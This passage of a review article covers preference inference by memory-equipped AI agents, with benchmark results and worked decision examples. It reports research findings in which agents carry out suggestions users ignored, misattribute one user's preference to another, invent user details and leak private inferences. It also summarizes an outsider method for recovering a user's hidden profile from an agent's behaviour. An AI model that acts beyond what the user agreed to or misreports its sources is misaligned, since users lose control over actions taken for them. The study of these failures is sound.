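Averaged over the four domains, the best memory method scored 33.1% with this model and 33.6% with the other, GLM-5.3-Flash. Simple searches through the sessions came within a percentage point of both scores. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a compressed version of the whole history scored 42.0%, higher than any memory method. Elaborate processing can also take many tokens. In a smaller test with 32 users, one method used 108 million to build its memories and 3.4 million to answer questions with them.

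The third row of the table matters most because it shows that finding the evidence is only part of the problem. Even when given the right sessions, the model was wrong in 42% to 61% of cases. The task is fair, since human reviewers who saw similar selections of evidence picked the intended answer almost every time in food, finance and software. In travel, they did so about 89% of the time when they gave an answer. The last row is less informative than it looks because it includes the required action, so the model only has to match that action to an option.

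Zhang and colleagues didn't test the strongest current models, which might do considerably better. The histories are also synthetic. The finance and software questions mostly test whether a model can piece together decisions the user confirmed in sessions far apart, so they are less useful than the food and travel questions for measuring how well a model infers a taste from behaviour.

The same limits apply to the 0.92 for three quiet bookings. That figure comes from comparing a user who prefers quiet with one who prefers the centre, and it leaves out a user who wants quiet only when travelling for work. If all three trips were for work, this third user would have made the same bookings. More work trips wouldn't distinguish them from a user who always prefers quiet, but one holiday booking could. The figure also holds only if the user made the choices rather than just accepting the agent's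 proposals.

For the Porto user, an entry that keeps these limits in view might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Chose a quiet street over the centre at nearly the same price |
| Evidence | One booking, 3 March, after viewing nine hotels; result of the stay unknown |
| Scope | Two nights, one guest; other kinds of trip unknown |
| Status | Active, awaiting confirmation from the user |
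| Review | At the next hotel booking, whenever that is |

The agent should store the plan to visit Porto in a separate entry that expires at checkout. The request for Lisbon doesn't include the number of guests or the purpose of the trip, so the agent can't yet tell whether the entry about quiet streets applies.

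## Actions that do not reflect the user's own preference

Even three bookings at quiet hotels for unrelated trips reveal the user's taste only if the user chose the hotels freely and for themselves. The log may look the same if the user didn't have a free choice or was booking for someone else.

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Position or default | The site listed the quiet hotel first | Record the order and anything preselected |
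| Gift or errand | The room was for a colleague | Compare the guest's name with the account holder's |
| Shared account | The user's partner made the booking | Look for separate profiles, devices or voices |
| Habit or impulse | The user booked late at night and regretted it | Ask later whether they would choose it again |
| The agent's own action | An agent picked the hotel | Record who chose, at the time |

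### Position and defaults

Suppose that 40% of the travel site's users book whichever of two hotels comes first, and the rest choose by the noisy-rational rule. Leave aside the chance that the Porto user was exploring. If the quiet hotel came first, the chance of booking it was

If the user prefers quiet: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.93

If the user prefers central: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.47

If the page listed the quiet hotel first, the agent's belief that the user prefers quiet rises from 0.50 to only 0.66. If it listed the central hotel first, only a user who compared the two would have booked the quiet one, and the belief rises to 0.88. A choice that goes against the default is much stronger evidence than one that follows it, but the agent can't tell them apart without a record of how the page ordered the hotels.

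The site can estimate the share of users who book whichever hotel comes first, here 40%, by randomly swapping the order for some users. That share equals a hotel's share of bookings when it comes first minus its share when it comes second.

Bharadhwaj and Srivastava (2018), in *New tab page recommendations cause a strong suppression of exploratory web browsing*, logged every icon that a browser displayed when someone opened a new tab. If a person visited a favourite site while its icon was showing, the researchers put the visit in a separate category, because they couldn't tell how much of it was due to liking the site and how much to the icon being within reach.

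### Gifts and shared accounts

A booking for someone else affects the calculation the same way an exploratory booking does. If there is an even chance that the Porto room was for a colleague whose taste the agent doesn't know, the agent's estimate of the probability that the user prefers quiet rises to 0.69. The log records that there was one guest, but not who it was.

The booking may still be informative about the colleague, so the agent should keep it and record whom it concerns. Lu and colleagues give the example of a user whose partner is vegetarian. That fact stays in memory but is left out when the user orders dinner alone. Likewise, the record of an oat milk order marked "this delivery only" keeps the exact quantity but doesn't affect later orders.

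On a shared account, the agent also has to work out who is speaking. *AFA* (2026) describes a grandmother who asks a voice assistant about her medication and gets an answer shaped by her grandson's questions about games. The paper's system identifies the speaker by voice and keeps a separate memory for each person. Conversations among several people are harder still. In *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), the best memory system answered only 46.0% of questions about such conversations correctly, and a simple keyword search matched or beat most of the systems.

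Labelling each preference with its owner helps only if the model follows the label. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested agents that pool memories across users. In one setup, every preference was labelled with its source's name, and the prompt told the model not to copy other users' exact preferences. One user's recorded preference was for extra ice in their milk tea. The agent ordered the tea hot, which was another user's preference, and attributed the choice to the first user's own earlier preference.

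### Habit, impulse and considered judgement

A habit can outlast the preference that started it. Someone may still book the same hotel chain on every trip because of loyalty points that expired years ago. People can also act on impulse and choose something they didn't want even at the time.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

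They model a person on a media platform as two selves. The impulsive self responds only to the item in front of it, while the reflective self looks ahead and decides whether to visit at all. The model has four quantities:

- **Moreishness, p:** the probability, after each item, that impulse carries the user on to the next one.
- **Span, q:** the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
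- **Value, v:** the average worth of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- **Outside value, W:** what the time spent on one item would be worth elsewhere.

A visit has two parts. The reflective self first enjoys 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net worth of v − W. It has then had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to trigger the impulse. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W. So:

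average number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the utility would be negative, the user stays away. The table shows some invented cases with v = 1.8 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Average items | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 6.4 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.80 | 8 | 1.0 |
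| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 0 |
| Slightly more again | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0, stays away | 0 |

A platform that observes only the length of visits can't distinguish the second row from the third. Visits grow from five items to eight in both, but the user is better off in the second row and much worse off in the third. If the platform keeps making the content more moreish because visits keep getting longer, it ends up in the fourth row, where the user gains nothing from visiting. Making the content any more moreish would cause the user to quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the content that maximizes engagement leaves the user with zero utility. The platform in their model aims only to make users happy, so the harm comes from treating behaviour as preference, not from a profit motive.

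They also prove that the most engaging content can differ from the best content for the user for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a long series of tutorials where one short video would have been enough. If nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has about the same value, maximizing engagement is close to the best policy.

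An agent that learns from accepted offers can make the same mistake. Suppose a user asks it to plan home-cooked dinners but accepts its offer of a takeaway at eleven most nights. If the agent judges the user's preferences by what they accept, it will offer more takeaways, and the user will probably accept those too.

#### Checking for impulse

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking some users how satisfied they were after a visit, or how long they had wanted to stay. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop consuming. Another test is to put a break in the feed, because someone who is still interested will carry on, while someone who was only hooked will often leave. The platform can also count how many people come back, since long visits by fewer and fewer users are a warning sign. For takeaway orders, the agent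 could compare those placed at eleven with those placed at six for the same evening.

#### Is the reflective self the true one?

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a person's reflective preferences are the real ones. Their model doesn't show this, and their result depends on it. In the model, the impulsive self also gets pleasure from each item, but the utility formula leaves this out. In the third row, the user consumes three items on impulse, and the formula subtracts 1 for each. If the pleasure from each item added 1, it would cancel the subtraction, and the utility would return to at least 4.0.

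People can also be wrong when they reflect. Someone may say in a survey that they want documentaries because they would like to be the kind of person who watches them, and then enjoy comedies more. People may also reach different conclusions at different times, such as planning a strict diet on Sunday and sincerely changing their mind on Wednesday. An agent that always sided with the plan would treat that change of mind as a weakness.

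Kleinberg and colleagues accept that appealing to impulse need not harm people. In their model, when content becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish, some moreishness can be best for the user, although maximizing engagement still drives the user's utility to zero. They acknowledge that the model treats users as static and so leaves out habit formation.

Their weaker conclusion still holds despite these objections. People can behave the same way with content they are glad of and content they regret, so behaviour during the visit can't separate the two. An agent can act on this without deciding which self is the true one. It can store "orders takeaways at eleven" and "asked for home-cooked dinners" as separate entries, each with its date and source, and avoid replacing the second with the first just because more events support the first.

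### Reading the agent's action as the user's

When a system acts for a user, some of the choices in the log are the system's. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a related case, in which an assistant suggests a standing arrangement and later treats it as agreed. For example, an assistant might offer to decline all future sales pitches. One user accepts, while another changes the subject. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it for the first user and ask the second.

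The researchers wrote 160 scenarios and placed them in histories of 18 sessions. They counted a pair of cases as correct only if the agent acted when the user had accepted the suggestion and asked when the user had ignored it. The best combination of model and memory system got 23% of the pairs right. An agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to carry out the suggestion or ask would get 25%. All four models were lightweight, so stronger models may do better.

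Giving the agents more information sometimes made them perform worse. With one model and memory system, adding the text of the suggestions raised the share of ignored suggestions that the agent carried out from 26% to 53%. Adding a note of whether the user had accepted the suggestion raised the share of correct pairs from 9% to 34% for one model and from 7% to 41% for another, but left a third model near zero. Chen and colleagues also built an extension that records acceptance and checks consequential actions against the record. It improved every combination of model and memory system they tried.

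Models also have trouble recognizing their own words. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open models a series of word pairs, some complete and some with a second word for the model to supply. When asked immediately where the second word had come from, the models always recognized their own. When asked only after the whole series, and not told whether their answers were right, they attributed 62% of their own words to the outside source, but claimed only 24% of the words they had been given as their own. Single words are much simpler than preferences, and these are not current frontier models, but an agent that makes the same mistake will take its own guesses for the user's wishes.

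The software around the model can directly detect whether a click came from the user or from a tool call, and it should record this at the time. Asking the user months later is a poor substitute, since people misremember what they made with AI and what they made alone (*The AI Memory Gap*, 2025). *Reglos* (2026), a memory system, links every stored fact to its source messages and marks it as the user's belief, an objective fact or something the assistant said. For memories without such marks, a developer could use the scale from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), which rates each of ChatGPT's memories from "directly stated" by the user down to "unsupported or contradicted".

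The travel site has a harder problem, because it receives the agent's clicks but not the user's instructions. Dastidar (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, examined 370,000 posts by 47,000 agents and concluded that it's impossible to tell from individual actions whether an agent acted on its own or on its operator's instructions. A preference the site infers from those clicks may be the agent's rather than the user's.

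### How an inference confirms itself

An agent's actions determine what goes into its memory, and the memory shapes what it does next. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that because of this loop, one bad entry can affect many later steps.

Suppose the agent starts with a 0.69 probability that the Porto user prefers quiet, and books quiet hotels for the next three trips without showing the user any others. It would have made the same bookings for a user who prefers the centre, so the probability should stay at 0.69. If the agent counts these bookings as the user's choices, each one multiplies the odds by 2.23, and the probability rises to 0.96.

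The user did leave the bookings in place, which is some evidence that they prefer quiet. If 30% of users who prefer the centre would change such a booking, compared with 5% of those who prefer quiet, one unchanged booking raises the probability that the user prefers quiet from 0.69 to 0.75. But this assumes the user would think of the alternatives without seeing them, and people who see their usual options may look for others less often.

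#### The new-tab experiment

Bharadhwaj and Srivastava tested this with 80 volunteers over two months. Browsers typically fill a new tab with icons of sites the user visits often. The researchers' extension replaced that page with one of four versions: the most visited sites, the least visited sites, the browser's default mix of frequent and recent sites, or nothing. It switched between them every five days without telling the volunteers.

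Participants visited 15% more distinct sites on average with a blank page than with the default page (the median increase was 12%). None of the 80 visited more distinct sites with the default. The researchers counted a visit as exploratory if the site was among the quarter that the person visited least. The share of exploratory visits rose by about 50% with either the blank page or the page showing the least visited sites. The effect sizes, 0.89 and 0.83 standard deviations, are large for a change to one page.

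The icons seem to be responsible. The increase in typed addresses of rarely visited sites came almost entirely from the new-tab page rather than from other pages, where the icons never appeared. About 80% of the change appeared in the first session after a switch. That is too fast for a change in taste, and it fits the finding from memory research that people who see part of a list recall fewer of the other items. However, among 42 participants who continued for longer, exploration with a blank page kept growing over seven weeks, so habit probably also plays a part.

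The effect is small, at about 0.5% of all page visits. The measure also counts some visits that aren't exploratory, such as a yearly visit to a bank's site. But an agent learns about new tastes mainly from rare visits, so losing a third of them would matter more than the 0.5% suggests.

#### Assistants with memory

Language-model assistants have a similar effect on what users see. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 preferences from real conversations and wrote an open question for each, in the same category but about a different situation. For instance, if a user preferred Python for one kind of cloud program, the question could ask which programming language to use for some other job. Six models answered each question ten times, with five kinds of memory, and a judge grouped equivalent answers.

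With a memory, the models gave effectively the same answer all ten times for about 34% of the questions, compared with 6% without any history. The researchers also measured variety by entropy, which is zero when all the answers are the same and rises as they spread over more kinds. Entropy was 34.7% lower with a memory than with the full history in the prompt. The full history hardly reduced variety, so the narrowing seems to come from picking out a preference and placing it next to the question. Telling the models to give diverse answers had little effect, and raising the randomness of their output didn't close the gap.

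Some of this narrowing may be what users want, because a person who likes Python for one job may well like it for another. Tan and colleagues accept that whether a stored preference applies to a given question is debatable. They used fixed histories, so their study covers only the first half of the loop and doesn't test whether people who get narrower answers go on to explore less. The browser experiment covers that second half. The first half could well lead to the second in a language-model agent, but neither study followed users through the whole loop.

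The loop could also change the user's preferences. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites earlier research in which personalized systems shaped people's preferences over time instead of adapting to them. After years of staying in quiet hotels, the Porto user might come to prefer them, and the agent's inference would then be right partly because the agent had acted on it.

### Keeping the log informative

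For each choice, the agent should record which options the user saw, in what order, whether one was preselected, who made the choice and for whom. It can then give less weight to choices made from a narrow set. Suppose the agent believes with probability 0.69 that the user prefers quiet, and shows them five hotels in Lisbon at similar prices. The table uses the same noisy-rational rule as before and assumes that the user is choosing, not exploring.

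| Hotels shown | Belief after a quiet booking | Belief after a central booking |
|---|---|---|
| Five quiet | 0.69 | Not possible |
| Four quiet, one central | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Three quiet, two central | 0.92 | 0.18 |

If the agent lists five quiet hotels, it can't learn from the user's booking whether they prefer quiet. Replacing one with a central hotel lets the agent find out that it was wrong, though a user who does prefer quiet gets one fewer suitable option. Chan and colleagues' robot needed occasional pulls of every arm for the same reason. The central hotel has to be one the user might book, since users with either preference would reject a bad one. Its position on the list should also vary, or the agent will mistake the effect of the order for a preference.

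As with other counts from the log, a program should apply the discount, and it should leave out the agent's own bookings.

Making the list longer is riskier than making it more varied. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each extra option improves the best choice available but also adds another chance to trigger an impulse, and the list that maximizes engagement tends to be longer than the one that is best for the user. Replacing a fifth quiet hotel with a central one avoids this problem because the list stays the same length.

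## Acting on an inference, asking about it or leaving it unused

An agent that lists five hotels leaves the decision to the user. If the user has told it to book one, and it infers that they prefer quiet hotels, it can book a quiet one, ask first or leave the inference unused. The best choice depends on how sure the agent is of the inference and how bad a mistake would be.

### The decision rule

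Suppose that booking a quiet hotel is worth 10 to a user who wants one and costs 30 to a user who doesn't, because they have to cancel, pay a fee and search again. Asking "Shall I book somewhere quiet?" costs the user 3 in time and attention. If they say yes, the agent books. If they say no, it leaves the choice to them, which is worth 0. With p as the agent's belief that the user wants quiet, the expected values are:

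Act: 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30

Ask: 10p − 3

Do nothing: 0

Asking beats doing nothing when p is above 0.3, and acting beats asking when p is above 0.9.

| Evidence | Belief | Act | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Porto booking alone | 0.69 | −2.4 | 3.9 | Ask |
| Three quiet picks in one session | 0.86 | 4.4 | 5.6 | Ask |
| Three quiet picks in three sessions | 0.92 | 6.8 | 6.2 | Act |

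At an estimated probability of 0.92, acting is worth only 0.6 more than asking. If the agent is overconfident and the true probability is 0.85, acting is worth 4.0 and asking is worth 5.5. An agent that hasn't checked its confidence scores against real outcomes should therefore ask when its confidence is only just above the threshold.

The wording of the question matters too. Asking "Quiet street or centre?" lets the agent book the right hotel whatever the user answers, so asking is worth 10 − 3 = 7 regardless of what the agent believes beforehand. Acting without asking is worth more only if the agent's belief is above 0.925, and the evidence from three sessions leaves it just below that.

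### When the act cannot be undone

For the yes-or-no question, acting beats asking when

p > 1 − (cost of asking / cost of a mistake)

The benefit of acting correctly doesn't affect the choice between acting and asking, because a user who wants quiet gets the hotel in both cases. The table keeps the penalty for asking at 3 and changes only the penalty for a mistake. The last column applies if the agent starts at 0.50 and each quiet booking comes from a separate session.

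| What the agent would book | Cost of a mistake | Act above | Quiet bookings needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A room with free cancellation | 5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| A room with a cancellation fee | 30 | 0.90 | 3 |
| A non-refundable week | 100 | 0.97 | 5 |

With free cancellation, the agent may as well book a room and let the user change it, as long as it tells them in time. It should ask before booking the non-refundable week, even after four quiet bookings. Questions are also more disruptive at some times than at others. If the user is driving and the penalty for interrupting them is above 7.5, asking is never the best choice in the original example. The agent should then book if its confidence is above 0.75 and otherwise wait.

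*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for them to check, depending on that probability and the benefits and drawbacks of each option. When it couldn't identify a day and time, it opened the calendar to the most likely week. Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when a system is unsure. For the Lisbon request, that could mean listing quiet hotels first and leaving the booking to the user.

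A fixed confidence threshold ignores the stakes, so it can't suit both booking a refundable room and booking a non-refundable week. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the expected benefit of a user's answer with the effort of giving it. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, this method matched or beat thresholds that the researchers had tuned by hand for each task.

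Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the same principle to open-ended requests, where nobody can list every possible intent in advance. Their system, REVOIR, works in three steps:

1. A language model proposes several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. For each candidate question, the system simulates the user's answer, updates its beliefs and estimates how good its next action would be.
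3. It subtracts the costs and asks only if asking has a higher expected value than acting.

A question can reveal a lot about a user without helping the agent decide what to do. Asking whether the Lisbon trip is for work would tell the agent more about the user, but if every affordable hotel is on a quiet street, the answer wouldn't change the booking. Methods that choose questions by how much uncertainty the answers would remove can still select questions like this one.

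On a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the simulated users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also satisfied more preferences than an agent that always asked, by around six percentage points. REVOIR compares several candidate plans before it acts, so some of the gain may come from better planning.

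Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let users correct the agent after it acted. A correction gives the agent information, just as an answer does, so REVOIR often calculated that asking first would gain nothing. General reasoning models adapted less well, and asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

### How well agents ask

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on travel planning. A simulated user at first asks for flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars or restaurants without stating their preferences. The agent has up to 20 turns to ask questions, search a database and choose options. When it asks about something relevant, the user answers indirectly. For example, someone who prefers direct flights might say their schedule is packed. If the conversation makes no progress for several turns, the user volunteers a preference.

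When the models could submit only one option per item, no model uncovered more than 26.3% of the preferences by asking. GPT-4o did best, choosing a suitable option for 36% of the items. About 82% of its searches were valid, but only 28% of its messages to the user related to a real preference. Finding a preference and using it are separate skills, since Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered more preferences than GPT-4o but scored slightly lower overall.

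When GPT-4o could submit several options for each item, its score rose from 0.33 to 0.71 because it covered more possibilities, even though it uncovered only 15% of the user's preferences instead of 27%. Longer conversations didn't reliably help, since they often became repetitive or went off topic.

These are 2025 models, and the simulated users had no history for an agent to consult. *π-BENCH* (2026) tests newer models on work that continues across sessions. Its five simulated users are a researcher, a marketer, a pharmacist, a law trainee and a financier, each with 20 tasks in a shared set of files. The tasks contain 524 hidden intents, such as a file format agreed in an earlier session. The agent can satisfy an intent without being told, ask a focused question about it ("Anything else?" doesn't count), or leave the user to bring it up.

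| Model | Met unprompted | Asked about | User had to bring up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 63.2% | 10.5% | 26.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.6% | 11.2% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.8% | 12.3% | 30.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.3% | 9.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.3% | 8.4% | 47.4% |

The nine models in the study differ mainly in how many intents they meet unprompted. They all used focused questions for only 8% to 12% of the intents, and asked about 15% to 28% of those they didn't meet unprompted.

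The benchmark's proactivity score is the share of intents that the agent either met or asked about, averaged over tasks. It ranged from 43.1% for Kimi K2.5 to 67.0% for GPT-5.4. A separate score for finished work ranged from 52.1% to 67.6%, with Kimi at 61.6%. Kimi's score for finished work doesn't show how much the user had to spell out during the tasks.

Past sessions helped the agents anticipate what users wanted. When the researchers removed the earlier sessions that a task depended on, proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 percentage points, while the score for finished work fell by only 2.5. But the proactivity score gives a lucky guess the same credit as a good question and doesn't explicitly penalize asking too much, so it can't show whether an agent asked at the right level of confidence.

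Memory may also make an agent less likely to notice missing information about the user. In *The Severance Problem* (2026), every model identified fewer missing facts about the user with a memory than with no personal context. The rate of invented details rose from 1% to between 3.7% and 11.7%. The paper proposes giving the model a list of the kinds of personal context it may lack. The scope field in the Porto entry is already a small version of such a list, since it marks other kinds of trip as unknown.

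### The case against frequent questions

People delegate work to save effort, and they save little if the agent asks about everything. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the timing of an interruption also affects the outcome of a task, and that people need time to recover from a badly timed one. There are also questions that users can't answer well yet. Someone who has never stayed in a city centre, for example, may not know whether they would like it.

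The first two objections have good replies. So far, asking too much has been a smaller problem than asking too little. Qian and colleagues saw many models in UserBench guess early, but rarely saw one hesitate and keep asking for information. REVOIR's results suggest that an agent can learn more from fewer questions if it asks only when the answer would change what it does.

The quality of the questions is a bigger problem than their number. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), models tend to ask generic, safe questions that reveal little. In *Tell Me More!* (2024), Qian, He and colleagues trained a model to ask one question at a time and suggest possible answers. This makes the exchange less pushy and can help people work out what they want. For a stay in Lisbon, "Quiet street or centre?" is easier to answer than "Do you have any preferences?"

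An answer can also be useful for more than one task. For a single trip, acting at a belief of 0.92 is worth 0.6 more than asking. But if the user's answer also settles the next trip, asking once is worth 0.92 × 20 − 3 = 15.4 over the two trips. Acting both times without asking is worth 2 × 6.8 = 13.6, assuming the agent learns nothing from the first booking. An agent that considers only the present task will therefore ask too rarely about lasting preferences. But an agent that does ask has to find out whether the answer covers both trips, to avoid treating a remark about Lisbon as a general preference.

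The third objection is harder to answer. When the user doesn't know what they like, the agent can show them both kinds of hotel or suggest a refundable room so they can change their mind.

### Accurate inferences used badly

So far, acting on a correct inference has always been worth 10, but its value depends on the situation. A user who wants quiet hotels gains nothing if the agent mentions this while explaining Portuguese verbs. If the inference concerns an illness or a divorce, bringing it up may harm the user. In that case, acting on the inference has negative value even if it is correct, and no level of confidence justifies it. Asking about it would be just as intrusive.

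Researchers call this over-personalization: the use of personal information, even when accurate, where it is irrelevant, repetitive or unwelcome. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, built 1,700 test items from the long conversations of 20 people. The items cover three problems:

- **Irrelevance.** The question doesn't call for personal information. Some questions are unrelated to anything in memory, while "baiting" questions only look related, as when a keen runner asks how to fix a running tap.
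- **Repetition.** The model gives nearly the same answer to different questions about one of the user's interests.
- **Sycophancy.** The model agrees with a false statement, confirms a memory that the user never shared, or always takes the user's side in a moral dispute.

Hu and colleagues tested six models without memory and with each of four memory systems. Adding a memory system lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini. A higher score means more restraint. Recall comes from a separate test of how well each system answers questions about past conversations.

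| Memory system | Unrelated questions | Baiting questions | Overall restraint | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 83.1 | Not tested |
| Plain retrieval | 77.6 | 59.0 | 56.0 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 46.3 | 6.1 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 40.5 | 56.8 |
| MEMOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 41.9 | 77.9 |

MEMOS had by far the best recall, so a developer who compared these systems only on recall would have chosen it. But it was also one of the most intrusive systems, and was much less restrained than plain retrieval.

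The size of the drop needs careful interpretation. A model without memory has no personal details to bring up, so it scores almost perfectly on irrelevance by default. Repetition makes up 52% of the items, and the researchers measured it by how similar the answers were, but users may want some of that similarity, as with the narrower answers in *MemBubble*. The models tested are also not the strongest available today. The results are clearest for unrelated questions, because personal details don't help the user there.

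Part of the cause is that memory systems return something for almost every request. Even for unrelated questions, they fetched many entries, most only distantly similar in meaning. The models then gave the retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. A stricter similarity cutoff would help with unrelated questions but not with baiting ones, where the memories closely resemble the question. *PairPref* (2026) also makes the point that a memory can be on topic and still not belong in the answer.

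Hu and colleagues also tried five ways of filtering or condensing memories before the model answers. The most effective one raised the restraint score by up to 20.0% but lowered recall by as much as 8.5%. Those that kept recall stable raised restraint by at most 6.7%. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) changes only how the memories are arranged in the prompt. This reduced the use of facts from unrelated areas of life by 8% on average, compared with inserting all the memories unstructured.

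A developer can also write the rule into the model's instructions. One prompt in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instructs the model to use a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer to the current question, and to prefer a generic answer to one with personal details forced in. This matches the decision rule, since a memory that doesn't improve the answer has no benefit to outweigh the risk of using it.

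#### The same memory helps one model and harms another

PersonaMem-v3, the benchmark built from social-media histories, tests restraint in three situations. The user asks a general question that needs no personal information, asks something while going through a sensitive event such as a divorce, or returns to a topic where personal details would now be unwelcome. Jiang and colleagues gave two models either the user's full history or a memory the model had written itself.

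| Model | Full history | Written memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.4% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 69.9% |

The written memory lowered restraint in GPT-5.5 and raised it in Gemini 3.5 Flash. The paper gives slightly different scores in different places, but the direction is always the same. Gemini improved most around sensitive events. It revealed private information in 36.6% of its answers with the full history and in 6.5% with the written memory.

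To check whether Gemini's memory had simply left out the sensitive facts, the researchers swapped the two models' memories. GPT-5.5 did worse with Gemini's memory and Gemini did better with GPT-5.5's, so the contents don't explain why the models' scores moved in opposite directions. Adding 40 raw posts about sensitive events alongside the memory lowered Gemini's score by 5.5 points and GPT-5.5's by 2.5, whereas adding 40 ordinary posts changed each score by less than a point. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Gemini responds more strongly to raw events and treats a written profile as background. GPT-5.5 seems to treat everything in the profile as safe to use.

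Agents that searched the history themselves did well on these tests. Claude Opus 4.8 with search scored 87.3% on general questions, 73.1% on sensitive events and 83.4% on unwelcome personal details. GPT-5.5 showed more restraint when it searched than when its prompt contained the full history, possibly because it saw only the parts it had looked for. Developers should therefore retest restraint after changing the model or how it reads the user's history.

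#### Staying silent

Some agents can also send messages that the user didn't ask for. PersonaMem-v3 includes cases where no message is needed. Claude and Gemini models stayed silent in 79% to 89% of these cases, and GPT-5.5 in 43% to 48%. But a model that rarely sends unrequested messages would do well on these cases anyway. When the user was about to make a mistake, such as asking about a train to Newark when their calendar showed a flight from JFK, no model handled more than 13% of cases correctly. The Claude agents especially often stayed silent when a message would have helped. A test of restraint should therefore also include cases where the agent ought to send a message.

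### What an agent's choices reveal

An agent's actions can reveal what it has inferred, even if it never mentions the inference. Suppose the Porto user's agent writes to ten hotels and asks each for a room facing away from the street. The staff never see the user's profile, but they can guess that the user prefers a quiet room. Asking for a special meal or a step-free room could reveal something more private.

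*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies how much an outsider can learn about a user from how the user's agent behaves. The outsider is someone the agent normally deals with, such as a service provider or a colleague, who can only make ordinary requests and see the agent's replies and actions. When a request leaves a choice open, the agent's choice may reflect what it knows about the user. A single choice has many possible explanations, but a consistent pattern across different tasks narrows them.

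The method scored 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the recovered claims matched the user's hidden profile, while the best of seven earlier attacks scored 0.10. The method also recovered more than the earlier attacks on each of three commercial memory services.

Replacing a user's raw messages with a short profile hides their wording but may still reveal what they meant. Li and colleagues found that much of the information still leaked when replies were checked individually. Stronger controls that also considered earlier requests reduced the leakage but made the agent less useful to its own user.

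Some leakage is unavoidable, since a hotel can't provide a quiet room without knowing that the guest wants one. The agent can still limit what it reveals, for example by searching for quiet hotels itself and writing only to the one it means to book. When an inference is sensitive, the agent should also weigh what others could learn from its actions, which may be a reason to ask the user first.

### Seeing, correcting and deleting an inference

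A user can correct an inference only if they can see it. Jiang and colleagues point out that a memory written in plain language allows this, because users can read it, find outdated or wrong entries and edit them. It would also help to show the evidence, since "prefers quiet hotels, from one booking in Porto" is easier to judge than "prefers quiet hotels".

The agent can also explain an inference when it uses one, for example by noting that it has put quiet hotels first because of the Porto booking. However, PersonaMem-v3 counts blunt statements such as "I know you like X" as a failure, because people may find them creepy. A "why these hotels?" link beside the list would let users see the reason without the agent announcing it every time.

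A user's correction should change more than an entry's wording. If the Porto user says that quiet matters only before early meetings, the system should record that limit in the entry's scope field. It should also store the correction separately from its own inferences, or the next quiet booking could overwrite it.

If the system deletes "prefers quiet" but keeps the Porto booking, it may infer the same preference the next time it reads the log. To prevent this, it can delete the booking as well, or keep a note not to draw that conclusion. The note still records what the user wanted removed, so for sensitive matters the user should be able to choose between the two. The system also has to delete any further conclusions it drew from the deleted preference.

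Agents don't always follow a user's correction, as Lu and colleagues found with retracted preferences. PersonaMem-v3 also has users tell their feed to show more or less of a topic, then checks the ranking one, three and seven days later. The models scored between 73 and 78 out of 100.

Little is known about whether people would inspect and correct their profiles. PersonaMem-v3 has no real users who could do so. The participants in Shaikh and colleagues' study readily judged statements about themselves, but the researchers had asked them to. One Reactant user checked an agent's reasons against the record, but was a colleague of the developer. Until there is better evidence, developers shouldn't count on users to find profile mistakes on a settings page. A correction button next to the Lisbon hotels would at least be visible while the user is looking at the result.

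## Testing whether an agent has inferred the right thing

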